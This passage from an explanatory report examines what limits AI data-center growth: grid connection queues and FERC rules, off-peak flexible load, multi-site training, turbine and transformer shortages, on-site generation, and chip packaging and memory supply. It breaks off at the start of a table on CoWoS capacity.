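There is also no reliable count of real demand, because a developer can ask several utilities about the same data center, and each may add it to its own forecast. ComEd, the Chicago utility, told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW by 2032, enough to nearly triple its peak. Some of this growth will be real, but nobody can tell how much until developers have to commit money.

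### Two queues that depend on each other

A utility may finish the wires to a data center before the region has enough generation to serve it. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction for the year beginning June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to a FERC order on faster connections for power plants (FERC, 2026). The plants that could fill this gap are also waiting to connect. PJM stopped reviewing new requests from power plants in 2022 to clear its backlog, and planned to start again in 2026.

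PJM has since added several shortcuts. A new plant can take over the connection of one that is closing, or use spare capacity at an existing connection. A one-time program moved some plants ahead of others. Under a temporary fast track that opened in July 2026, PJM considers up to ten large plants a year. Each must exceed 250 MW, have the support of the state's siting authority and be ready to run within three years, according to the newsletter Energy Central. The process takes about ten months from request to agreement. Demand is growing by more than 5 GW a year, so ten plants would have to average over 500 MW to meet that growth on their own. Turbine shortages could still hold them back.

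ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, connects power plants without making them wait for upgrades to the wider network, then reduces their output when the lines are full. Under this "connect and manage" approach, getting from request to agreement has taken about 23 months on average since 2010, compared with about 36 months for ordinary service elsewhere.

It isn't obvious that other regions could match Texas just by offering interruptible service. Most already offer it, and Rand and colleagues found that plants choosing it got their agreements in 35 months, statistically no faster than the rest. Texas may be quicker because its studies are simpler and don't have to settle who pays for distant upgrades. Its approach also costs plant owners sales whenever ERCOT cuts their output.

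ERCOT's separate queue for large users has grown very quickly. The online summary *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)* puts requests at 226 GW in November 2025, more than two and a half times the highest demand ERCOT had ever served. Utilities could not connect nearly that much in a few years, and developers almost certainly don't intend to build it all. Texas has since restricted new projects.

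### What FERC has decided about large users

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard national rules for connecting large users. FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders requiring each regional grid operator it regulates, a group that excludes ERCOT, to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. The law firm Willkie notes in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that this method has worked before and limits the risk of lawsuits. Sorg and Paullin report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that the Trump administration had wanted more. But commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

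FERC proposed to define a large user as a new commercial or industrial site that draws at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It excluded sites that share a connection with a power plant, and is handling those separately. For large users, it wanted a clear application and study process, more openness about upgrade costs, and agreements that stop those costs from falling on other customers. It also wanted services for users who can cut their demand, and a way to study a large user together with a nearby power plant.

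Its model was partly the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's special studies for large users and a faster process for power plants that are built to serve them and are no more than two substations away. In June FERC approved an SPP service that lets a large user connect before the upgrades are finished and draw power whenever the grid has enough. The user can keep this service for up to seven years while it arranges the upgrades and generation needed for full service.

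FERC expected SPP's study deposits to discourage speculative requests, but they are probably too small to discourage many. The main study requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if SPP has to run a detailed electrical simulation. Even with the simulation, the total is less than a thousandth of one percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt site's computing equipment and buildings.

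PJM's proposals go further. Bielak (2026), in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework*, described a plan to study power plants and large users together in about 12 months:

1. Before the process starts, software checks each application for missing or faulty data.
2. Over the next three months, PJM runs three to five quick rounds of study. In each round developers see the estimated cost and construction time of their upgrades, and they must put more money at risk to continue. By the end, they have posted security for the full estimated cost and have a provisional agreement.
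3. PJM and the transmission owners spend eight months on the full study, including the tests that they can't simplify.
4. The parties take one month to complete the final agreement.

Studying new power plants and data centers together could avoid some upgrades, since a plant built beside a data center may leave the flow on distant lines almost unchanged. Requiring developers to guarantee the cost of upgrades should also remove duplicate requests sooner, because few will do so at five sites to use one. PJM proposed a single one-year review when the major operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). But the year covers only PJM's own work. The local utility would still run its own process for the physical connection, and construction would come afterwards.

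FERC has been less willing to let PJM impose cuts on data centers. In October 2026 it rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM curtail large users that hadn't brought matching new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It had also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted new large users to wait until there was enough generation and transmission for them, according to RTO Insider. FERC has been more receptive to voluntary services. It ordered PJM to offer interruptible service to data centers beside power plants, including an interim version they can use until their upgrades are ready.

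### Using the grid outside peak hours

Interruptible service is attractive because utilities build for the highest demand of the year, which usually comes on a few very hot or very cold days. At other times many power plants are idle and most lines have spare capacity. A data center that used less power during the peaks could run on that capacity for the rest of the year.

A Duke University team measured how much spare capacity there might be. Norris, Profeta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Load Growth*, studied 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply with demand in each area, which together serve 95% of the US grid. They compared the hourly demand in each area with the highest demand its planners were already prepared to serve. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how much of its energy it would have to give up to keep the total below that peak:

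share of energy cut = sum over all hours of (demand + new load − peak, where positive) ÷ (8,760 × new load)

In a hypothetical area, demand peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 90 GW for only 50 hours a year, averaging 95 GW in those hours. Adding a constant 10 GW load would push demand above the old peak by an average of 5 GW during those hours. To avoid this, the new load would have to cut its use by 250 GWh a year, about 0.29% of the 87,600 GWh it could otherwise use.

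The Duke team found room for 76 GW of new load, about 10% of the country's peak demand, with cuts limited to 0.25%. A limit of 0.5% made room for 98 GW, and 1% made room for 126 GW. A 0.25% cut equals the energy a user would draw in 22 hours at full power each year. The new users would usually have to give up only part of their power at a time, so the cuts would be spread over about 85 hours.

Data centers could make these cuts by running their own generators, moving work to another site or slowing down. Slowing down would cost most developers little. If a gigawatt of computing costs $38 billion and lasts five years, losing 0.25% of it would cost $19 million a year. A developer with everything else ready would lose about 400 times as much computing by waiting a year for full service.

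The Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study, calls the result a first-order estimate, and there are good reasons to doubt that developers could use all 100 GW immediately. The method treats each area as a whole, so it doesn't show whether a particular line would overload. In the earlier example, a 1,000 MW line was full even though the region might have had plenty of power. Operators also take plants and lines out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, which leaves less room in mild weather than the demand figures imply.

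Much of the room is also outside the areas where data centers need it. The study found room for about 18 GW in PJM at the 0.5% limit, but PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW of demand by 2030. Even the 18 GW looks optimistic given PJM's auction shortfall, because the method assumes planners have enough generation for the existing peak.

Grid operators are more likely to accept a promise to cut demand if they can be sure the cuts will happen. SPP requires equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect a large user remotely. It also normally limits how quickly a large user may change its demand, to 20 MW a minute, because sudden swings can disturb the grid. At that rate a one-gigawatt data center would take 50 minutes to shut down, so it needs advance notice of most cuts. "As available" service also doesn't guarantee developers a maximum number of hours without power, which matters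 to their lenders and customers. So far, operators have mostly offered this service as a temporary arrangement until full service is available. Having tens of gigawatts of data centers rely on it permanently would be a much bigger step, since they would all have to cut back at the same peaks.

### Splitting a training run across sites

A developer could also look for smaller amounts of power in more places. In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether a 10 GW training run could be split across many smaller sites. It chose 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center near each one. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic network would link the data centers in a ring.

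The run would use data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. After each batch, the sites combine their results and make the same adjustment to every copy. The question is whether they can exchange the results quickly enough. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which would need about 1.8 million adjustments:

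time per adjustment = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

It allowed about 5% of that, or 250 milliseconds, for communication. Light in the fiber takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the results takes longer, because 72 trillion numbers at 16 bits each come to about 1.15 million gigabits. A connection of 6 million gigabits a second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would transfer them in about 190 milliseconds. The total of just under 220 milliseconds is within that allowance, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

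The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the servers. Companies have already tried the method on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Splitting the training run across 23 sites makes it easier to find power, but the developer would need 23 grid connections instead of one, from several utilities and under different state rules. Each connection would be smaller and more likely to fit on existing lines, and the utilities would lose less if the developer went bankrupt. The gas plants have spare capacity mainly because they are used to meet peak demand, so the data centers would probably have to use less power when the plants were busy. The sites also depend on one another during training, so a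 power cut at one could delay the other 22 unless the software could continue without it.

Epoch AI therefore expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread a training run this widely. One large campus needs fewer permits and has fewer long-distance links that can fail. It can also run training methods that exchange too much data to work over long distances, which matters to a company that doesn't know how it will train models in five years. Above about 10 GW, Epoch AI thought the difficulty of finding enough power in one place would outweigh these advantages, and developers would link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

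## Can data centers get power while turbines and transformers are scarce?

A campus of several gigawatts needs large transformers to draw power from the grid and new power plants to supply it. Manufacturers can't make enough transformers or large gas turbines to meet demand. Many developers have therefore ordered smaller generators to install beside their data centers, but few of these generators are running yet.

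### Why transformers are slow to arrive

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. Two coils of wire share a steel core, and the ratio of the two voltages equals the ratio of turns in the coils. Utilities transmit at high voltage because the same power then needs less current, and less current means less heat lost in the wires:

power lost = (power sent ÷ voltage)² × resistance of the line

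Transmitting electricity at ten times the voltage cuts the loss by 99%, so power plants need their own large step-up transformers to raise the voltage before the electricity leaves.

The biggest transformers weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers design most of them for a single location, so they can't stockpile them. Skilled workers wind the copper coils largely by hand and dry the insulation for days before filling the tank with oil. The cores need a special electrical steel that only one company makes in the United States.

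Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall short of demand by 30% for power transformers and 10% for the smaller distribution transformers, according to Quartz. In the second quarter of 2025, large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and step-up transformers for power plants took 144. Since 2019, prices had risen 77% for large power transformers and 45% for step-up transformers. Imports made up about 80% of the US supply of power transformers, so tariffs made the shortage worse.

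Manufacturers are expanding, but slowly. Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to take full ownership of, was investing about $300 million in its US and Mexican factories. That spending was due to peak in 2026 and lead to sales in 2028, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a summary of an investor call. Hitachi Energy is building a plant for large transformers in Virginia, which it plans to open in 2028. Wood Mackenzie's analyst expected shortages to last well into the 2030s.

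It is unclear whether the shortage has eased since 2025. GE Vernova's managers told investors that Prolec had no obvious capacity bottleneck at the time, which fits poorly with a 30% shortfall. But in June 2026, *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) described utilities that promise a data center 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers any sooner. The paper comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. The example doesn't show how common such delays are, but it suggests that buyers still had to wait about as long as in 2025.

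### Why turbine makers can't catch up

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades. The blades turn a shaft that drives both the compressor and a generator. The heavy turbines that utilities buy produce roughly 400 MW each. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, so the plant turns about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity instead of about 40%.

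The hottest turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with internal channels for cooling air. Few foundries can do this, and jet-engine makers want the same castings. Wood Mackenzie attributes the turbine shortage partly to these hot-section parts and to a lack of specialized workers, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Turbine makers would not solve either problem by expanding their assembly plants.

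Three companies have about 80% of the market for the largest turbines. Jaffe (2026) reported how much each had under contract in the summer of 2026.

| Maker | Under contract | Delivery and expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | Taking reservations for 2031; planned in late 2025 to reach 24 GW a year by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Running its plants around the clock; announced $1 billion of US factory investment in early 2026 |
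| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines only) | Sold out through 2028; planned in 2025 to double its output within two years |

GE Vernova's total was only 46 GW at the start of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. At that shipping rate, it would need almost ten years to deliver its current commitments. Delivering them all by the end of 2031 would take about 21 GW a year, nearly double its current output. Utility Dive reported that the company has added hundreds of factory workers and machines. In September 2026 its chief executive said it was speeding up this year's capacity additions by 50%, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog* (2026).

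Turbine makers have good reason to be careful, because the gas boom of the early 2000s ended in a bust. A new production line takes decades to pay for itself, and some of today's demand may be less solid than it looks. The 116 GW reported by GE Vernova (2026) includes slot reservations, which are places in the production schedule that customers have paid to hold before placing a full order. Some slot holders have no data center for their turbines and hope to resell. In one resale, the buyer paid 16% above the factory price, or 46% with all costs included, to get a turbine years earlier.

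By most measures the turbine shortage is still getting worse. According to Foley & Lardner (2026), Wood Mackenzie put global orders at 110 GW against 60–70 GW of manufacturing capacity. Wood Mackenzie also found that prices had risen 195% since 2019 and expected them to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, July 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery five years ahead.

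The turbine shortage shows some early signs of easing. GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). If it shipped about as much in the first quarter as in the second, it signed only about 12 GW in the third quarter, down from 20 GW in each of the previous two. The headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* fits this estimate. New competitors are also winning business. ServerNews has reported that Doosan Enerbility of South Korea overtook Siemens Energy in US turbine orders. But GE Vernova expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year, at an average price per kilowatt nearly 50% higher than in 2025.

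### What developers use instead

In December 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI computing cluster outside Elon Musk's companies ran on grid power. Nine months later, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generators to run AI data centers (*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, 2026). Some of these sites will have no working grid connection. Many others will use their generators until a grid connection is ready and then keep them as backup.

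On-site power usually costs more than grid power. In *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026), the energy economist Fowlie cites $100–165 per megawatt-hour for on-site gas in the United States, against $90–95 from the grid. Fowlie also gives a reported price of $140–160 per megawatt-hour for power from two 200 MW off-grid plants that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio. Developers pay the higher price because a year of delay would cost them far more.

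Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the data company Cleanview, has the most detailed public list of projects, based on permits, company filings and satellite images. The table combines the survey's figures with those of Holbrook and colleagues and some rough estimates explained below.

| Source of power | Wait | Cost | Running at US data centers, mid-2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
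| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | About a year for some 2024 orders; new factory slots now after 2030 | About $1,000/kW for one new model, turbine only | At least 1.86 GW | High fuel use; main makers sold out |
| Piston engines | 8–19 months for one 2 GW order | $140–160/MWh at Meta's Ohio plants, which also use turbines | Little | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Under a year for one 328 MW order, as planned | About $2,900/kW | Little | Limited factory output; no record at gigawatt scale |
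| Solar with batteries | 1–2 years | At least $8 billion per steady GW | 12 MW at one site | Land; weak response to short circuits |
| Restarted reactors | About 4 years, as planned | About $1,900/kW | None on site | Very few candidates |
| New reactors | 2030s | About $16,000/kW at the last US plant | None | Cost and construction time |

**Small turbines** came first because some of them arrive nearly complete. GE Vernova says it can install its trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days. Turbines at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis supplied 1,498 MW in mid-2026, three-quarters of the on-site power Thomas found running in the country. The developer Crusoe ordered ten aircraft-derived turbines in December 2024 and finished installing ten at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in January 2026. If these are the same machines, they took thirteen months from order to installation.

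Most new customers can no longer get these turbines that quickly, because utilities want them too. Holbrook and colleagues report that manufacturers have no free production slots until after 2030. Developers have turned to unusual suppliers. ProEnergy rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines into 50 MW generators, and Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator before. The US Energy Information Administration has estimated that engines from retired military aircraft could supply up to 40 GW, but those engines have been out of use for more than a decade on average, and nobody knows how many still work.

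Small turbines also waste fuel, because most have no steam turbine to use the exhaust heat. A plant burns about 8.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour at 40% efficiency and 5.7 million at 60%. With gas at $4 per million Btu, the difference comes to about $100 million a year for one gigawatt of steady power. That is small compared with the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of computing, though the extra pollution is a more serious concern.

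**Piston engines** work like those in trucks and ships. The high-speed types produce 0.5 to 4.5 MW each, and the fastest reach full power in about seven seconds. Fewer utilities want them, so data centers face less competition. In January 2026, the developers of the Monarch campus in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Its Austrian competitor INNIO plans to increase output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030. Engine supply is growing faster than turbine supply, but engine orders are also growing quickly.

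A large site needs many engines. Monarch's 2 GW, for example, requires about 1,000 engines of 2 MW each. Caterpillar suggests overhauling the top end of an engine after 20,000 hours, or about every two and a half years of nearly constant use. Monarch's crews would have to do about 400 of these overhauls a year, more than one a day. Nobody has run Caterpillar engines at this scale.

**Fuel cells** generate electricity by reacting natural gas with oxygen instead of burning it. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, and its cells emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines, so air permits are easier to get. This is partly why Oracle switched to them for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW plant in New Mexico for a data center that OpenAI will use. In May 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed a contract for an initial 328 MW of fuel cells, which it planned to have running by the end of the year.

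Bloom's fuel cells are expensive, and its production is limited. In January 2026, American Electric Power exercised an option to buy $2.65 billion of them. Thomas thinks they are for a 900 MW project in Wyoming, which would make the price about $2,900 per kilowatt. In mid-2026 Bloom could make only 1 GW a year, and it hoped to reach 2 GW by December. Even at that rate, Project Jupiter alone would use more than a year's output.

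**Solar panels with batteries** need no gas or air permit and on paper cost little per megawatt-hour, but running a data center on them day and night is harder. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 GW of panels, plus about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last sixteen hours without sun. At roughly $1.2 billion per gigawatt of panels and $200 million per gigawatt-hour of storage, that costs $8 billion, without allowing for cloudy weeks. The panels would cover around 40 square miles.

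The best working example of a data center run on solar and batteries is a very small one in Nevada. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run it since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that it had power 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the average US grid customer. Fowlie notes that almost all off-grid construction uses gas, even in sunny West Texas. She guesses that this is because solar takes longer to build and is harder to move to the next site.

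**Nuclear power** can't help much this decade. In 2024 Constellation agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island for Microsoft. The restart was expected to cost $1.6 billion and happen in 2028. The three closed US reactors with serious restart plans total little more than 2 GW, and they will feed the grid rather than a single campus. The last new plant, Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and opened seven years late. Meta has agreed to buy power from several nuclear companies, including from a proposed campus of small reactors that might start around 2030, but it is building gas plants in the meantime. Meta has also bought power from a reactor that already runs, but this kind of deal adds to the region's supply only if it keeps the plant open or funds an upgrade.

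### Why an off-grid site needs spare generators

When one power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the loss, but an off-grid site has to own all its backup. How much it needs depends on the size of each generator.

Suppose a site needs a steady 400 MW and each generator works 95% of the time. If failures are independent and the site uses 20 MW machines, it has full power whenever at least 20 of its n machines work:

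chance of full power = sum, for k = 20 to n, of C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from n. The same reasoning applies to large turbines.

| Generators | Total capacity | Time with full power |
|---|---|---|
| One of 400 MW | 400 MW | 95% |
| Two of 400 MW | 800 MW | 99.75% |
| 20 of 20 MW | 400 MW | 36% |
| 25 of 20 MW | 500 MW | 99.88% |
| 26 of 20 MW | 520 MW | 99.98% |

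Holbrook and colleagues put average US grid availability at about 99.93%. The site could beat that with six spare small machines, which add 30% to its capacity. With large turbines, even a full duplicate set would not be enough. So although large turbines are cheaper to run, they are a poor fit for an off-grid data center, and they are planned for only one of Thomas's 59 projects.

Real projects have about this margin. Nebius is installing 328 MW of fuel cells to guarantee 250 MW, or 31% extra. The Frontier campus in Texas, which Oracle will operate for OpenAI, is getting 2.58 GW of piston engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's ratio of whole-site power to computing power implies that the campus could draw about 1.96 GW, so it also has about 31% extra.

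A failed gas pipeline would stop all of a site's gas generators at once, including the spares, so some sites need a second pipeline or stored fuel. Short circuits are another danger. On the grid, a short circuit causes a surge of current that trips the circuit breakers. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current to do this, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells can supply only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker. A site without engines or turbines therefore needs extra machines to supply the current, such as synchronous condensers, which are large spinning devices.

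AI training adds another problem because thousands of chips start and stop work at the same time. At Colossus 1, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings. Bloom uses supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation is 58 MW.

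### Pipelines, switchgear and workers

A developer who avoids the turbine queue still has to get gas to the site. One gigawatt of engines burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a nearby pipeline may not have that much spare capacity. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has a contract for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, roughly a seventh of the 5,230 MW covered by its pending air permit.

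How long it takes to get a gas pipeline depends heavily on location. Texas developers need few approvals for a pipeline inside the state, and several are building their own. A pipeline that needs federal approval takes longer. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line to new power plants that will serve Meta through the grid is due to take 19 months from filing to first gas. The pipeline for Project Jupiter was due on August 15, 2026, but on that date it didn't yet have an approved route. The builder now promises February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May and full power only in mid-2028. The pipeline is therefore at least as serious a bottleneck for Jupiter as the generators, and legal challenges to the air permit could delay the project further.

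On-site power also needs many of the same electrical parts as a grid connection. Hundreds of small generators have to feed into one system through transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that control the flow). Data centers use much of the same equipment inside their buildings. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming a bigger constraint than the generators. Generating power on-site can spare a developer the wait for a utility's largest transformer, but the developer still needs other transformers that are in short supply.

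The shortage of skilled workers may be the hardest to avoid, since every kind of power plant needs some of them. SemiAnalysis estimates that the data-center boom will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Electricians do about 30% of the work on site, and the firm expects their share to approach 40% by 2030. Training an electrician usually takes four or five years. At the peak of construction, a large combined-cycle plant needs about one worker for every two megawatts. On a one-gigawatt campus, the workers building the plant could be a fifth to a quarter of everyone on site.

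Which workers run short depends on the type of generator. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and there are only 10,200 in the country. Piston engines need no boilermakers, but they do need electricians and millwrights, whom the data center needs too. Fuel cells avoid the scarcest trades, and Bloom trains its own installers. Builders can also assemble the mechanical and electrical systems in factories, which SemiAnalysis estimates cuts labor on site by about 63% and the hours of licensed electricians by about 85%. Even so, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported in September that shortages of labor and equipment were threatening projects backed by the biggest technology companies.

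### Plans against results

Thomas found 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of nearly 90 GW. Cleanview's first count, in February 2026, had listed 46 data centers and 56 GW. The status of the larger total in mid-2026 was:

| Status | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1.99 GW | 2.2% |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.09 GW | 1.2% |
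| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |

Fowlie repeated these figures in October but described the 90 GW as additional to the 2 GW, when the 90 GW already includes it. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported a similar gap in March. The research group BloombergNEF had found 2 GW of on-site gas operating at data centers worldwide and 114 GW planned. It counted about 7.5 GW under construction, far more than Thomas did. The two may define construction differently, since Thomas also lists 7.8 GW at sites where builders have started on the data center, but the generators haven't appeared yet at many of them.

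Turbines provide at least 93% of the operating capacity in Thomas's count. In mid-2026, the shift to engines and fuel cells therefore consisted almost entirely of orders, and operators had little experience of running either at a large AI site. That should change soon, since Holbrook and colleagues expected the Frontier campus to start running on its engines shortly after September.

SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about the coming years. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that on-site power would supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. They expect yearly data-center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. The grid gains only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, which other customers also need, and they expect its spare capacity to run out by 2027. Their forecast for on-site power is the demand left over after the grid has supplied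 what it can.

This method measures how much on-site power developers would need, which may be more than they can build. If generators, pipelines or electricians arrive late, the gap could instead keep some data centers from opening. Utilities could also narrow the gap by connecting more data centers that agree to cut their use at peak times, because the forecast includes only dependable capacity.

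The same authors wrote in June that the limits on GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's turbine output had been far easier to overcome than many had feared. Their firm's September figures support this, at least for orders. Data-center developers ordered about 20 GW of on-site generators in the second quarter, and the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the 75 GW on order with the 53 GW of capacity of all kinds that the US grid added in 2025. With the same proportion of spare generators as Frontier, 75 GW could run about 41 GW of computing equipment.

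However, Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to be powering only about 3 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2026. They also describe a growing resale market for turbines from failed projects, so even a binding turbine order doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. If data-center additions grow steadily between SemiAnalysis's two figures, they will reach about 42 GW in 2028. Supplying more than half of that on site would require over 21 GW of new capacity in one year, before counting spare generators, compared with about 10 GW in Thomas's best case for 2027.

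On-site power could still supply half of new data centers in 2028 if grid connections are also late and fewer data centers open overall. The forecast would then get the share right but overstate the amount of power. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs more cautiously expected on-site plants to meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data-center demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). That estimate came before most of the recent orders, so it probably understates how much on-site power developers want, though it may be closer to how much they can finish building.

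Much of this should be settled within the next year. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW of on-site generation to be running by the end of 2027, and Frontier and Jupiter together account for 5 GW of the planned capacity. Frontier has buildings under construction and engines on order from an established maker, while Jupiter still needs a pipeline, an air permit and more fuel cells than Bloom could make in 2026.

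## How far do chip packaging and memory limit the supply of AI chips?

A developer that has secured power also needs chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the processors and joins many of them to their memory. That memory comes almost entirely from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. All four companies are expanding, but they can add some kinds of capacity much faster than others.

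### From wafer to server

TSMC makes processors on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material. Repeating this cycle for dozens of layers takes about three months. The lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimeters at a time. Nvidia's recent AI chips need more area than that, so each contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies.

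Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by thinning memory dies, stacking eight or twelve of them on a base die and connecting them with vertical wires. Nvidia's B200 chip has eight stacks, which together deliver about 8,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 50 for an ordinary server memory module. Speed matters because the processor has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as it generates a reply. Reading 160 gigabytes of parameters once takes 0.02 seconds from the eight stacks but would take 3.2 seconds from one ordinary module.

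TSMC joins the pieces in an advanced packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Machines set the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, which spreads the connections out to fit a board. Once the chips have been tested, server makers mount them on boards, add networking and cooling, and install them in racks.

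One badly attached part can ruin a whole package of expensive silicon. If a package has two dies and eight memory stacks, and each is attached successfully 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages will work (0.99¹⁰). Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98%, which requires each part to be attached correctly about 99.8% of the time. TSMC therefore can't get much more output by reducing defects and needs more packaging lines.

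### Why packaging ran short before processors

When demand for AI chips took off, they were a small part of TSMC's processor business but the main use of its CoWoS packaging. Even in 2025, AI processors brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue. The company could shift factory capacity to them from phones and other products, but phones don't use CoWoS, so it had no similar reserve of packaging lines. According to the market research firm TrendForce, TSMC expected demand for AI processor wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026.

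Large AI chips also use up packaging capacity faster than processor capacity. A wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimeters, enough for 32 two-die chips if every die works. An interposer for two such dies and eight memory stacks covers about 2,800 square millimeters, so only about 16 fit on a wafer. Each processor wafer can therefore need up to two packaging wafers. The packages are still growing. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 investor call.

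TSMC doesn't usually publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers, but it has said capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Most of the wafer figures below come from equipment suppliers, as reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), and the upper figure for 2024 comes from TechPowerUp. The 2023 figure is calculated back from 200,000 wafers in 2027, assuming growth of 80% a year. The same calculation gives 34,000 for 2024 and 62,000 for 2025, so the suppliers' figures fit TSMC's growth rate fairly well.

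Memory makers rarely give comparable figures for HBM, so the table uses Micron's estimates of worldwide sales. In December 2025, Micron forecast sales of $100 billion for 2028, and the last two figures in the table assume steady growth from 2025 to that level. They are probably too low, because demand and memory prices have risen a lot since the forecast.

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Worldwide HBM sales |
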